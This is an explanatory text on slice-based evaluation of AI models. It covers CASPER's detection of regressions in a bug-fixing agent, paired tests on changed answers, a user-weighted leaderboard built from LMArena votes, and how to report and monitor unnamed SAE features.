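A better average score can hide slices that got worse. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent that fixes bugs in real software, using 500 issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It grouped the issues by whether the agent's old version had solved them and by how that version had worked, such as the share of its steps spent on testing.

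| Change to the agent | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| First change of prompt | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second change of prompt | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Some of these declines may be noise. The slices contained only 5 to 19 issues, and a single additional failure counted as a decline. CASPER also tends to select slices in which the old version nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed, and a slice with only successes can't improve. Suppose both versions have a 95% chance of solving each of eight issues, and the old version solved them all. The new version will still fail at least one of them about 34% of the time, by chance alone.

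To save time, CASPER runs the new version on one to four issues per slice and ranks the slices by how likely the new version is to do worse on them. Its ranking scored 8% to 49% better than a random order on a measure of how early the affected slices appeared. For the change from Sonnet to Opus, the improvement was 14% with one issue per slice and 46% with four, which meant running 208 of the 500 issues. These results are for the best of 12 configurations on each dataset, so a developer who had to choose one in advance might see less benefit.

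Once a slice has been confirmed, the evaluator can run both versions of the model on the same inputs and count the answers that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Suppose the old version got 30 of 200 date questions wrong and the new version gets 42 wrong, because it fixed 8 errors and introduced 20. If we treat the results as two separate samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. If we look at just the 28 answers that changed, and assume changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur only about 4% of the time.

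If developers have trained the model on those questions, the evaluator needs new ones, and a written description makes them easier to find. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the description "bicycle partially occluded by a person" from their benchmark to find such pictures in a separate training set. Giving those pictures more weight in training raised a detector's average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary training on bicycle pictures.

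### Letting users choose the slices

A model's users may care about different slices from its evaluators. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a leaderboard on which users choose and weight the kinds of prompt that matter to them. The leaderboard uses about 136,000 votes from LMArena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. About 30% of the prompts concern software development and AI. The ranking of models for data processing and analysis correlated at only 0.60 with the overall ranking. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for that category.

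Ten people who had built or evaluated AI models tried the tool. Several read example prompts and dropped subcategories that didn't match their needs. One ignored a model's 100% win rate in mathematics education because it was based on so few votes, and another added related categories to get a larger sample.

Choosing slices can't fix a poor measure of quality. On mathematics questions where one answer was right and the other wrong, voters picked the right one only 74% of the time. Jung and colleagues also warn that users may define slices too narrowly or build their organisation's biases into them. The weights given to slices can also change the ranking. If model A wins 60% of its coding comparisons and 45% of its writing ones, and model B wins 50% and 55%, A ranks first whenever coding counts for more than half. A company using such a ranking to justify a purchase should fix the weights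 before it sees the results.

### When nobody can describe the feature

Sometimes a feature predicts failure on new data, but every description of it fails the test or people can't agree on one. The evaluator should still report the feature, because the weakness is real even if nobody understands it. A neutral name such as "feature 2071" is safer than a descriptive one that may be wrong. The report can also give the SAE, the layer, the activation threshold and the error rates above and below it. It should include a random sample of the inputs that activate the feature and some similar inputs that don't, because the strongest examples alone often suggest a theme that the rest lack.

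An unnamed feature can also help with monitoring. Suppose it is active on 1% of the inputs a product receives, and the model gets 30% of those wrong but only 5% of the rest. A reviewer who reads 100 random answers will find about 5 errors, while one who reads 100 answers to inputs that activate the feature will find about 30. Those errors may eventually suggest a description that fits the feature, which the evaluator can test like any other. Reviewers should keep reading some random answers as well, because about 94% of the model's errors in this example occur when the feature is inactive.
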